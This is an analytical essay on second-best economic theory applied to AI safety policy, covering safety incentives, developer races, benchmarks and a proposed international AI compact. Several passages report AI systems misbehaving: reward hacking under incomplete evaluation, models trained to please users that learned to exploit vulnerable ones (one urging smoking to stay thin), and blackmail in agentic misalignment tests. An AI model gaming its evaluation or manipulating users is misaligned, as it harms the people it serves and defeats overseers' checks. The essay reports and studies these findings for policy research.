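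Paying no bonus is best only if the worker does a reasonable job for a fixed fee. An AI company may do some safety work without a reward, because its staff care about safety or because an accident would be expensive. If it would do no unrewarded safety work, cancelling the bonus would remove the tested work without replacing it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom call their results "variations on the general theme of second best". The usual rule is to pay for each task at its full value. When the school cannot pay for one task, full value is no longer the right payment for the other.

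In an AI company, tested and untested safety work probably compete for the same researchers and computing power, which makes C₁₂ positive. But some work could serve both. For instance, a better method for inspecting a model's internals might improve the model's test results and expose faults that no test covers.

### Incomplete objectives inside an AI system

An AI system can behave like the teacher if its designers give it an objective that leaves out part of what they want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement,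 which are easier to measure.

Suppose those two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partly optimised | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Further optimised | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The system does good at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce. Once each exceeds 5, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh the gains. This is another reversal, because a more powerful optimiser would improve outcomes if the objective were complete but can make them worse when it is incomplete.

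Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete objective eventually leads to a loss if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must become impossible or undesirable, as is typical when each further gain is worth less or takes more resources than the last. Second, something the designers left out of the objective must be able to fall far enough. In the table, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage. If the total had started below 14.1, even full optimisation would have raised it.

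One remedy is to make the system hold everything outside its objective constant, so that any gain it makes is a real gain. This is safe, but it can prevent the system from making any gain. In the example, the system could not raise the sum of revenue and engagement with diversity and well-being fixed at 7.

Another remedy is to revise the objective regularly so that it always targets whatever would add the most value for the resources used. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the designers revise the objective. Combining the two remedies leads to the best outcome in the model. The designers repeatedly have the system increase the attribute worth most at the margin by sacrificing some of the one worth least, while everything else stays fixed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) mentions another approach from the same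 literature, limiting how powerfully the system can optimise.

The designers in this model can see all four attributes, even though the objective names only two, whereas the school in the earlier model cannot see higher-order thinking. Revising the objective therefore helps with things that designers forgot or found hard to write down, but not with a danger nobody can detect, because the designers would not know when to revise.

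### What a fixed budget implies

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training. An AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, and its evaluators check only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to what its designers really want. If a quality is worth w to the designers and the evaluation rewards it at r, the system acts as if it were worth

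λr + (1 − λ)w

when the evaluators check it, and (1 − λ)w when they do not.

Suppose two qualities are equally valuable and the evaluators check only one. If λ is one half and r and w are both 1, the system gives the checked quality twice the weight of the other. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the system splits 10 units of effort into 8 and 2, as in the first example. The overall result is then 5% lower than with an even split if the values of the two qualities add up, and 37% lower if the lower quality determines the result.

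Wang and Huang prove that unchecked qualities never get more effort than they would in the first best, and generally get less. This does not show that rewarding measured safety reduces overall safety, because the proof does not compare evaluation with having no evaluation. It also assumes a fixed budget of effort, which rules out the case in which a reward increases total effort.

They also argue that the problem grows as AI systems use more tools, because evaluators have to check how the tools work together as well as each tool separately. With 10 tools there are 45 pairs, so there may be 55 things to check. With 100 tools there may be 5,050. Evaluators who can check five things per tool would cover 91% of what needs checking with 10 tools, but 10% with 100. This calculation assumes that every pair is equally important and needs its own check, whereas a single realistic trial might test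 many pairs at once.

### Evidence from AI companies and models

The best evidence of displacement would be a developer cutting safety work that tests don't measure after someone began rewarding its test scores. No study appears to have measured such cuts, and outsiders would find them difficult to measure because they cannot see that work.

There is better evidence that some safety scores partly measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on about half of AI safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness, correlate strongly with a model's general capability and the computing power used to train it. Scores on bias tests correlate much less with capability, and scores for flattery and for the risk of helping to make weapons tend to get worse as capability rises. A regulator who rewarded high scores on the benchmarks that correlate strongly with capability would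 partly be rewarding developers for building more capable AI, which they already have strong reasons to do.

Scores can also miss dangers that appear later. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 fairly small language models to please simulated users, half of whom were easily led or wanted approval for a bad idea. One trained model encouraged a 23-year-old with hopes of a fashion career to start smoking to stay thin, but it gave a more cautious user sensible advice about stress.

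Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would learn to exploit vulnerable users. A test of flattery did predict this when users asked for general advice, where models with safer scores did less harm (a correlation of −0.87). On one test of discrimination, models with safer scores did less harm as life coaches (−0.64) but more in political conversations (+0.65).

This experiment supports the mechanism in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because training for user satisfaction made some models worse at something the reward left out. But the experiment rewarded user satisfaction, not safety or benchmark scores, so it does not show that pursuing safety scores makes models less safe. The larger models playing life coaches also learned to please users with much less harm, so the outcome was not inevitable.

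*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five large AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Over that period, the companies focused more on aligning and testing models before release and less on problems that arise in use, such as bias. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses.

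That pattern fits displacement, but it has other explanations. Strauss and colleagues mainly blame commercial incentives and outsiders' difficulty in getting data. Universities do not sell AI models, yet only 6% of their papers covered the same high-stakes topics. Companies also keep more of their findings private than they used to, so they may be publishing less without doing less research. A topic's share may also shrink only because other topics grew, as in the third row of the first table.

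The closest evidence to direct testimony comes from Anthropic, which replaced its safety policy in February 2026. According to GovAI, one of the company's reasons was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, since doing so would trigger costly protections or a pause. The employee who led the rewrite has written that he felt this pressure, although he does not think it led to unreasonable decisions.

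He also worries that the old policy drew the company's attention to a few prominent security measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave its computers, and away from many smaller improvements. That would be displacement, but he gives no figures and is defending the new policy. He also believes the old policy led Anthropic to build stronger defences against some kinds of misuse than it otherwise would have, so the same targets may have added effort in one area and diverted it from another.

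There is no comparable evidence yet on compulsory audits, which Illinois will not require until 2028.

### When measurement helps

Measurement can also reveal what developers have neglected. If the developer in the first example had started with 3 units of tested effort and 7 of untested, a bonus that shifted two units to tested effort would have raised safety from 3 to 5. Outsiders are most likely to improve safety with a new test if it covers something developers have been ignoring.

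Testers can also widen what they measure. After Anthropic reported much better behaviour on earlier blackmail tests, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched new simulated situations for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* and found other failures in models from several companies. Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to records of how AI systems behave in use, which would reveal more of the neglected problems.

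Trusting better scores too much can do harm even when improving them displaces no other work. In the third row of the first table, tested effort rises from 5 to 8 while safety stays at 5. A regulator who looked only at the scores might relax other precautions. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "false sense of security" problem but do not measure how common it is. They recommend using external auditors, remembering that serious faults may be hard to detect, and keeping the ability to withdraw or restrict a system after release.

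Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work instead. One person does the tasks that are easy to measure and earns a large bonus, and another does the rest for weaker rewards. An AI company could similarly separate the team that prepares for tests from the team that looks for unknown dangers. But if the bonus goes to the company, its managers can still move staff from the second team to the first.

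A company could prevent that by promising a minimum budget for the second team. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals. In the first example, guaranteeing 5 units for untested work would stop the bonus from reducing safety. Outsiders could check that the company had spent the money, but they would still struggle to tell whether it had spent it well.

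## Where does the comparison with AI strategy fail?

Critics attacked the theory of the second best even in economics, where Lipsey and Lancaster developed it. Some of the critics' objections are stronger for AI, where the possible losses are much larger and there is far less data.

### A lost guarantee is not a forecast

The 1956 proof shows only that nobody can assume fixing one distortion will help, not that the fix usually does harm. *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (Lipsey, 2017) calls the theorem a "purely negative, proscriptive result", meaning that economists can learn from it only what not to rely on. The theorem alone is therefore not evidence that a particular AI safety measure will backfire.

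Lipsey thinks governments can act without first calculating the second best for the whole economy. If a factory's smoke is clearly doing net harm, he would tax it without first tracing every effect on other markets. Some critics mistakenly take the theorem to mean that governments should do nothing until they have done the full calculation, but Lipsey replies that he would never have given any policy advice if he had believed this.

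The theorem also leaves open which way to depart from the ordinary rules, and a race can be a reason to do more about safety than would otherwise be ideal. In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the risk of catastrophe by 21 percentage points if they are racing. Under the best common rule, the same increase lowers it by less than 2 points, because the risk is already only 6%. The race cancels part of the benefit of extra safety research, but it also leaves much more risk to remove. (The model puts no value on the computing power that customers lose.)

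Another complaint is that people can use the theory to excuse almost any policy, since they can always point to some other distortion. Lipsey answers that people misuse first-best theory as well. Advisers have told developing countries to end "distorting" subsidies for sugar, after which subsidised American sugar wiped out the local industry and its workers stayed unemployed. He also expects anyone who wants to depart from a competitive market to justify it with well-reasoned arguments. Similarly, an AI developer that drops a safeguard because its rivals lack one should explain why the safeguard no longer helps.

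### One planner or several rivals

In Lipsey and Lancaster's proof, a single decision-maker chooses the best combination of quantities within certain limits. The outcome of an AI race depends on how several developers respond to one another, so nobody chooses it.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because other people's behaviour can be one of the limits. In the 1956 paper, the planner has to work around a monopolist that charges k times its cost. Gan's race has the same form. Under the best common rule, developers slow down until the value of another month's delay falls to 0.25%. In a race of three, they stop slowing down when it is still 8.3%, which makes k about 33, a very large markup. Better safety research does not change that figure, so someone who can improve the research but cannot stop the race faces the same kind of problem as Lipsey and Lancaster's planner.

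Hoff (2001) also criticised the theory for assuming a benevolent policymaker. Lipsey replies that the proof is about a policy's results, whatever the government's motives. A safety rule that a company lobbied for to hurt its competitors could still help or backfire in the same ways as one meant to protect the public.

But games differ from planning because a better option can leave rivals worse off, while a single well-informed decision-maker can't lose by gaining one, since it can ignore the option. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, making a powerful system slightly safer can leave both states worse off, because each is tempted to deploy it and cannot rely on the other to hold back.

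The outcome in that model can also depend on what each state expects the other to do. The two-distortion test gives only one answer for each pair of distortions, so it cannot represent the effect of these expectations.

### Why not end the race instead?

If a safety measure backfires because of a race, the obvious response is to end the race. Economists raised the same objection to the original theory. Hoff complained that Lipsey and Lancaster did not explain why the remaining distortion was "out of bounds for policy makers". McKee and West's *The Theory of Second Best: A Solution in Search of a Problem* (1981) cites the economist Peter Bohm, who had already recognised that if a government can act directly on the distortion, there is no second-best problem left to solve.

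Lipsey answers that an economy has many distortions, that governments create only some of them, and that nobody can remove them all at once. The one fixed distortion in the 1956 paper represents every distortion a government cannot remove in the circumstances.

AI development also has more than one distortion, so ending the race for market share would not alone remove them all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists several others. Developers invest too little in safety research, partly because others benefit from the results without paying for them. They also share a reputation, so each has too little reason to prevent an accident that would damage the whole industry. According to the paper, insurers could correct for these distortions, and a legal requirement to insure might be necessary.

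The objection still has some force, because a distortion that nobody can remove this year may be gone in five years. In the two-distortion example with both distortions at 1, removing only the first lowers welfare from −0.2 to −0.5, while removing both raises it to zero. Suppose the second distortion will disappear later, but the government can remove the first only now. Removing it is better than leaving it if the second will last for less than 62.5% of the period that matters. If the government could remove the first at any time, it would do better to wait until the second disappears.

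A measure may also change the distortion that the theory treats as fixed. If the White House accord persuaded Congress that no AI law was needed, it would do harm by prolonging weak regulation. This would not count as a reversal under the two-distortion test, which requires the remaining distortion to stay the same size but do more damage.

### What counts as worse?

People cannot agree that a safety measure has made things worse overall unless they agree on what matters. Wiens points out that the theorem requires a single standard of value that already weighs different goods against one another. In AI policy, people disagree about how to weigh the risk of extinction against a delay in the technology's benefits, or against the danger that a few people gain too much power.

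The disagreement does not always affect the conclusion. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays powerful AI by at most a year cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. The best rule without that limit delays it by just over four years and cuts the risk to 6%. The first year of delay removes 28 percentage points of risk, and the rest removes about 13 points a year on average. Someone would prefer the race to both rules only if they considered a year's delay worse than a 28-point increase in the risk of catastrophe.

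If the risk at full speed is only 25%, the choice is closer. The best rule then lowers the risk by 21 percentage points and, by the model's formulas, delays powerful AI by about two and a half years. That is a reduction of roughly 8 points per year of delay. A person who expects AI to cure many diseases might reasonably object to that trade, especially if most of the catastrophes would not cause extinction.

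Some people would not accept any increase in the risk of extinction, whatever the benefit. The 1956 proof does not apply to their values, because it relies on rates at which people would trade one good for another. They can still compare two measures by asking which leaves a lower risk of extinction.

Lipsey suggests using narrower goals, such as reducing pollution by a given amount at the least cost, and then watching for side effects. For AI, a lower chance of catastrophe is an obvious goal, but the side effects could be enormous. Having a single AI developer looks very safe in Gan's model, and the power that developer would have over everybody else would count only as a side effect.

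### Thresholds and losses that nobody can undo

The proof assumes that small changes have small effects. Wiens illustrates such a case with a patient who must take an ounce each of two medicines every day. The doctor explains that they work best together, but that up to an ounce, more of either is always better than less. The patient reasonably concludes that getting close to the full dose is fine. The theorem is a warning about situations that look like this one. If a small change could be disastrous, the danger of getting only part of the way to an ideal would be obvious without the theorem.

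Some models of AI strategy have thresholds of this kind. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a slight rise in the specialist's safety floor can make the developer stop all its safety work. Gan's model can also produce extreme behaviour if the race at full speed takes nine months instead of 18. If a developer's rivals spend half their computing power on capability research, the developer then does better either by almost stopping its own capability research or by racing as fast as it can. Calculations based on small changes would miss both jumps.

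The two-distortion test also assumes that each increase in a distortion does more harm than the one before. Lipsey shows that this need not be true. Under the welfare formula for his small trading country, the harm from each additional point of duty on one import starts to shrink once the duty passes about 106%. He infers that one large distortion can be better than two half as large. He claims that a 100% duty on one import does less harm than 50% duties on both, but his formula gives the opposite result. The single duty leaves people as well off as they would be with 95.2% of their free-trade consumption, compared with 98.1% for the two smaller duties. One large distortion can be better than two half as large, but in this country only when the single duty is above about 1,600%.

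For AI, the same problem appears much sooner. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that developers spend on capability research from 0.06% to 3.1% adds 27 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, while raising it from 50% to 95% adds only 6. Slowing a very fast race slightly therefore achieves little in this model, and most of the benefit comes from slowing it a great deal. The two-distortion test would suggest instead that the first small cut is the most valuable.

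A government can repeal a pollution tax that does more harm than good, but nobody could correct an AI safety measure that led to human extinction. This makes it more important to predict when safety measures will backfire, but also harder, because nobody can learn this by trial and error.

### When nobody can define the ideal

Lipsey himself raises the most serious objection. He argues that research involves uncertainty in which people cannot assign probabilities to the possible results. Two equally well-informed companies seeking the same breakthrough may choose different lines of research, and nobody can show beforehand which choice is better. Lipsey mentions Japanese and American firms that did this. As long as such choices keep changing technology, he says, economists cannot even define the conditions for the best use of resources, and they learn which use was best only after seeing the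 results.

In Gan's model of AI development, the ideal pace depends on how much researchers will learn about safety each month, which they cannot know in advance. If they learn three-quarters of the baseline amount, the best common rule limits capability research to 0.01% of computing power. If they learn twice the baseline amount, it allows about 2%. If they learn nothing, the best rule does not slow developers at all, because waiting only prolongs the danger.

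However, one can identify a reversal without knowing the ideal, by comparing the likely outcomes with and without a measure. When the rate of learning is between three-quarters of the baseline and twice the baseline, the risk is 3.5% to 7.4% under the best common rule and 44% to 89% in a race. Within this range, a common rule is clearly safer than racing, even though the right pace is very uncertain. A single rule for the whole range would do somewhat worse than the common-rule figures suggest, because each of those figures assumes a rule designed for one rate of learning.

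This reply does not fully answer Lipsey, because even comparing two outcomes requires some idea of how likely they are, and the probabilities in models of AI strategy are mostly guesses. A conclusion that holds under very different guesses deserves more trust than one that changes when a single guess changes slightly.

Lipsey also draws a conclusion from technological change that fits AI less well. In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, he argues that many so-called distortions drive economic growth, so removing them would often be a mistake. For example, a company with market power may spend its high profits on research. He treats the resulting growth as a benefit, but if AI is already advancing too fast to be safe, faster research increases the danger, and the distortions worth keeping may be those that slow research.

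### Imaginary boxes

The economist Richard Wagner complains that the theory is too remote from real decisions. In *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, he says it fills "imaginary economic boxes", adapting a criticism J. H. Clapham made in 1922 about the use of increasing and decreasing returns in policy analysis. Wagner accepts that the theory might be useful for blackboard demonstrations, but he thinks public issues call for plausible reasoning, which formal proofs cannot supply.

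Economists have since put data into some of these boxes. In the study of the American cement industry, for instance, they used decades of plant records to estimate when a carbon tax would do more harm than good. Lipsey agrees with part of the criticism. He describes policy advice as an art and wants economists to combine models with evidence, verbal reasoning and judgement about the particular case.

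Wagner's complaint is largely fair when it comes to AI. The predicted effects of cheaper computing power and of public information about rivals depend on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, and on how much a small lead helps a developer win. Nobody has measured either well. The models can help researchers decide what to measure, but they cannot replace the measurements.

### A test for claimed reversals

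Despite these objections, the theory can help people check whether a particular measure really backfires because of another distortion. Anyone who claims this should name the other distortion and then answer three questions:

1. Would the measure help if the other distortion were absent?
2. Do the two distortions offset each other, so that the fault being fixed was holding the other one back?
3. Is the remaining distortion large enough for the added harm to outweigh the direct benefit?

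If the answer to the first question is no, any harm has another cause. If the measure would help but the two distortions do not offset each other, the theory of the second best gives no reason to expect harm. If the answers to the first two questions are both yes, a no to the third means a partial offset and a yes means a reversal.

Analysts need to name the distortion before they know whether a policy failed. Lipsey counts incomplete information as a distortion, and almost every failed policy involves something somebody did not know. If analysts could choose the distortion afterwards, they could describe nearly any failure as a reversal.

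The safety improvement in the model by Stafford and colleagues shows how the test works. The named distortion is the rivalry between the two states. The answer to the first question is yes only for a state that would deploy the system early even without a rival. The answer to the second is yes, because the danger had been restraining the rivalry.

The third question is more complicated for AI strategy than in the two-distortion test, where a larger remaining distortion always makes a reversal more likely. With AI, a reversal happens only if the rivalry is strong enough to make both states switch to the powerful system, but not so strong that they were already using it.

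The table applies the test to the main AI cases.

| Measure | Model or source | Other distortion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research becomes 25% more productive, and risk falls to 66% instead of 63% | Gan | The race | Partial offset |
| A powerful system becomes slightly safer, and the chance of disaster rises from 9% to 21% | Stafford and colleagues | Rivalry between states | Reversal, if a lone state would also deploy early |
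| Running ahead of safety becomes less dangerous, so firms start to race | Fudenberg and Koh | Harm to others that firms ignore | Reversal, if that harm is large enough |
| Computing power becomes cheaper | Jensen and colleagues | The race | Reversal for safety, if safety becomes much harder as performance rises |
| Safety work postpones the first serious failure | Cappelen and colleagues | Nobody can stop AI becoming more powerful | Reversal, if the damage grows fast enough |
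| A weak safety floor binds one specialist | Laufer and colleagues | None needed | Another cause: the developer leaves the work to the specialist |
| A safety floor binds three specialists but not their developer | Laufer and colleagues | The developer gets only part of the revenue from its safety work | Reversal in some cases |
| A rule requires care when speed is worth the danger | Han and colleagues | None needed | Another cause: the rule is too strict |
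| Rivals' capabilities become public | Emery-Xu and colleagues | The race | Another cause, unless publication also has a benefit that the race outweighs |
| More developers enter the market | Gan | The contest and the hazard externality | Reversal, if the added risk outweighs customers' gains |
| A law requires full openness towards business customers | Xu and colleagues | The developer's market power | Reversal under some conditions |
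| One developer slows down alone, and risk falls from 75% to 57% | Gan | The race among the others | Helps, with no offset |
| A careful developer pauses and careless ones take the lead | Anthropic's argument | Careless rivals | Reversal only if its presence was making rivals much safer |
| Developers earn a bonus for safety test scores | Holmstrom and Milgrom | Outsiders cannot see untested work | Reversal, if the bonus displaces enough untested work |
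| A voluntary accord takes the place of a good law | No formal model | Weak regulation | Another cause: the accord prolongs the weak regulation |
| Safety research also speeds up capabilities | Guest and colleagues | None needed | Another cause, unless a race prevents developers from waiting |

Most of the reversals depend on a condition nobody has measured, usually because the answer to the third question is unknown. These models therefore show that the reversals are possible, but not that any has happened.

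### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

The last case in the table is what Guest and colleagues call the "relative progress problem". They are concerned with research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Such research can do harm if it advances AI's capabilities more than it advances the safeguards. They describe four ways in which it might speed up capabilities:

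- It makes existing systems more useful. Developers then earn more money to spend on the next systems, and the existing ones also become more helpful in AI research.
- It produces ideas that help developers build more capable systems. One team that found a way for models to handle longer texts credited research into how models work internally.
- Researchers may obtain safety funding for work that mainly improves capabilities.
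- Warnings about how powerful AI could become may encourage people to build it. Concern about large-scale risks was, to varying degrees, one reason people founded Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

Guest and colleagues think the second and fourth effects may be small, because many people are already trying to build more capable AI and its potential power already gets a lot of attention. They still expect alignment research to be very beneficial overall if funders choose it carefully.

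Research of this kind could do harm even without a race. Suppose a single public laboratory has no rivals and takes everyone's losses into account. It expects to build a dangerous system in 40 months and learns about safety at a steady rate until then. A new technique increases what it learns each month by 5%, but also lets it build the system in 36 months. If the laboratory builds the system as soon as it can, it will have 1.05 × 0.9 = 94.5% of the safety knowledge it would otherwise have had, so the technique will have made the project less safe.

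If the laboratory noticed the problem, it could wait the extra four months and keep the full 5% gain. If it noticed but could not wait because a rival was close behind, the race would have caused the harm, which would make it a reversal.

Two other problems that Guest and colleagues describe do depend on a second distortion. The "dangerous valley problem" arises when research makes a system safe enough for its developer to want to release it, but not safe enough for society. A developer that counted the harm to everyone else would wait. The "bad principal problem" arises when a system becomes better at doing what a malicious developer wants. The same improvement would help if the developer had good intentions.

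The remedies differ too. For the dangerous valley, Guest and colleagues suggest that regulators could have the power to block releases that pose too much risk to society. For research that speeds up capabilities, they recommend that funders choose projects that reduce risk more than they make AI useful. They also suggest that researchers consider sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards, though this would make the findings harder for others to check.

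## How should one choose AI policies when a fix might backfire?

Governments usually have to choose AI policies without knowing whether they will backfire. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in *Towards a Theory of Third-Best* (1977) that policymakers who have no idea in which direction to depart from a first-best rule should keep to it.

### The theory of the third best

Ng called this kind of ignorance *informational poverty*. His argument, as Lipsey explains in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, starts from an economy where every first-best rule holds, so the best tax on some good is zero. A distortion then appears in another market and moves the best tax up or down, but nobody knows which. A small tax would bring a gain if the best tax had gone up and a loss if it had gone down. Ng assumed that each further step away from the best tax does more harm than the last. The possible loss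 is therefore larger than the possible gain, and on average the policymaker does better to leave the tax at zero.

Many economists have cited this argument in support of first-best rules. In 2008, for example, an Australian government report said that aiming for the first best and ignoring other distortions would be "close to the mark".

Lipsey gives two replies. The first is that real policymakers never start from an economy in perfect order. Some tax is always in place already, and Ng's argument applies equally well from there. If policymakers don't know whether to raise or lower the tax, a small change in either direction loses more on average than it gains, so the argument favours the status quo, whatever it is.

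Lipsey's second reply is that harm cannot keep growing faster with distance. If it did, a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce a whole country's welfare to zero. But people would stop buying peanuts, and raising the tax after that would do no further harm. Where harm is levelling off, a small change in an unknown direction gains more on average than it loses, so Ng's argument fails. In Lipsey's small trading country, however, harm levels off only at rates that he admits are too high to matter in practice. He leaves open whether it would level off at lower rates in an economy with many goods and distortions.

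Ng (2017), in *Theory of Third Best*, argues that these objections do not invalidate the theory if it is interpreted correctly. *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* quotes his main answers. Ng says that economics is useless for public policy if policymakers should keep whatever status quo they have. He adds that his reasoning cannot justify staying at an arbitrary starting point, because nothing shows that welfare is highest there. Lipsey responds that he would keep the status quo only where nobody knows which way to move, and that officials' time is better spent on markets where somebody does know.

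### Where ignorance centres

A small example shows how they differ. Let x be the tax and s the best tax, which nobody knows, and let the loss be (x − s)². The first-best rule is x = 0, and the current tax is 0.5.

| | Best tax is −1 or +1, with equal chance | Best tax is −0.5 or +1.5, with equal chance |
|---|---|---|
| First-best rule (x = 0) | Average loss 1 | Average loss 1.25 |
| Status quo (x = 0.5) | Average loss 1.25 | Average loss 1 |

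The policymaker is equally uncertain in both columns, but the possible values of s centre on the first-best rule in one and on the status quo in the other. In general, the average loss from choosing x is (x − m)² + v, where m is the average of the possible values of s and v is their variance. Greater uncertainty raises v, which adds the same amount to the loss from every choice, so only m affects which choice is best.

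Ng therefore assumes that ignorance centres on the first-best rule, while Lipsey assumes that it centres on the status quo. In *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng agree that both theories are formally correct but still disagree about whether Ng's rule applies where the first-best rule is not already in force.

The two-distortion test gives some support to Ng. In its formula for removing x while y remains, ½ax² + cxy, the second term averages zero if the interaction, c, is as likely to be positive as negative, which leaves the direct gain, ½ax². With a, x and y all equal to 1 and c either 0.8 or −0.8, the fix brings a gain of 1.3 or a loss of 0.3. It is worth making unless the chance that the distortions offset each other is above about 81%. If y is 2, that threshold falls to about 66%.

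Lipsey's position is stronger where the status quo reflects knowledge that the policymaker lacks. If officials have adjusted a tax over many years in response to complaints and evidence, its present level is evidence of what the best level is. Few AI rules have existed long enough for this kind of adjustment. Some habits of AI developers, such as keeping security measures secret, are older and may exist for good reasons. Changing a policy also causes some loss. In the first column of the table, moving from 0.5 to 0 reduces the loss by 0.25 on average, so the move is not worthwhile if making the change causes a larger loss than that.

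For AI, a more serious difficulty is that being too lax and being too strict may not be equally bad. Let x now measure how strict a safety rule is compared with the first-best rule (x = 0), and suppose that being too lax is four times as bad as being too strict by the same amount. If the best level is equally likely to be −1 or +1, keeping to the first-best rule gives an average loss of 2.5. The best choice is x = 0.6, which reduces the average loss to 1.6. A policymaker who doesn't know the direction of the interaction, but thinks a catastrophe is far worse than a delay, should therefore be stricter than the first-best rule. This applies only to measures known to make AI safer when they are stricter. If strictness itself might cause the catastrophe, the policymaker no longer knows which error is worse.

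### Remedies from economics

Economists also have several ways to make a reversal less likely, and each has a counterpart in AI policy.

The trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati argued that the best policy acts directly on the distortion. If high wages keep an industry from hiring enough workers, a wage subsidy is better than a tariff, which also raises hiring but makes buyers pay too much. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, scientists can prevent a reversal by withholding a modest safety improvement, so that the technology stays frightening enough for both states to be careful. Withholding the improvement is like the tariff, whereas an agreement not to deploy the dangerous version would act directly on the rivalry and let everyone have the safer technology.

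To address an AI race at its source, governments would need a way to measure how fast developers are improving their systems, and authority over all the leading developers. *Second‐Best Theory* notes that modern research traces some distortions to limits on the tools that governments have. In such cases, developing a new tool, such as a reliable way to monitor computing power, may help more than adding another rule that relies on existing tools.

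**One option is to combine policies.** Lori Bennear and Robert Stavins, who study environmental policy, argue that several faults in a market can justify a combination of policies, even if one policy would be enough for a single fault. In the case of the polluting monopolist, the tax and the break-up each did harm alone but together reached the first best.

A similar combination can work in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms. In the earlier example, a new technique set off a race by cutting the yearly danger of running ahead from 6% to 4%, below the 5% that made pacing worthwhile. Suppose the government also fines a firm that runs ahead, by slightly more than 1% of its value each year. The danger and the fine together now exceed 5%, so both firms can go back to pacing themselves while keeping the safer technique available. The government has to be able to tell when a firm is running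 ahead. The fine also has to take effect no later than the technique arrives, so a legislature that passes the popular half of a package and postpones the other half has adopted a piecemeal fix.

One option is to **reduce every distortion by the same proportion**, an approach trade economists have studied for tariffs. In the two-distortion test, halving both distortions cuts the loss to a quarter of its original size, however the two interact. With both at 1 and c at −0.8, halving both raises welfare from −0.20 to −0.05, while halving only one lowers it to about −0.23.

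That guarantee no longer holds if any distortion stays unchanged. Lipsey criticises general rules for piecemeal improvement partly because the models behind them often include only a few of the distortions that exist. It is also unclear what halving secrecy or market power would mean in AI policy. The closest practical version is to cut every developer's capability research by the same percentage, which slows the race without changing who is ahead.

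**Conditional commitments.** A developer can promise to slow down if its rivals do. This protects it from falling behind, but if they refuse, it gives up whatever its restraint would have achieved alone. In Gan's model, a promise to cut research to 10% if the others do the same lowers the risk of catastrophe by 23 points if they accept and by nothing if they refuse. Making the cut regardless lowers it by 7 points. If an unconditional cut would never persuade the others to follow, the conditional promise is better when the chance of acceptance is above about 30%.

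A developer could also do both, by slowing down a little now and promising to slow down much more if the others join. Either way, it needs to find out quickly whether the others have slowed down as agreed. The condition should be precise, because a promise to match "comparable" restraint lets each developer decide that the others have not done enough.

**Reversible steps are preferable.** Suppose a measure is equally likely to be helpful, doing 1 unit of good a year for ten years, or harmful, doing 2 units of harm a year for ten years. Adopting it permanently loses 5 units on average. If the government can tell after a year whether the measure is harmful, and repeals it if so, adopting it gains 4 units on average. If the harm takes more than five years to show, adopting the measure loses on average even if it can be repealed.

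How reversible a policy is depends more on its effects than on its wording. A government can repeal a law that requires developers to publish their research, but rivals will keep what they have learned. A waiting period before developers release new systems is easier to undo, since ending it restores most of the earlier situation. A trial period doesn't help if a measure's first visible failure could be a catastrophe.

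### Would the Manchester Compact reach the race?

On November 30, 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI that he called the Manchester Compact. Britain chairs the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham hopes to reach the agreement there. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails:

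- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these limits how fast developers may go, although the government's main worry is speed. Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems. The institute stressed its uncertainty but warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute's *Technical primer* explains that as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, progress could outpace efforts to measure what the systems can do and to test safeguards.

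The first guardrail could limit speed indirectly, because a developer would have to show that people could still control a system before using it to build the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute sees no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. A strict reading of the guardrail might therefore stop development for some time, while a loose one would change very little. The institute plans to publish more detailed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, and these may show which reading Britain intends.

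Without a limit on speed, the compact would mainly make safety work more effective. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive while the race continues lowers the risk only about a third as much as the best common rule that delays powerful AI by at most a year.

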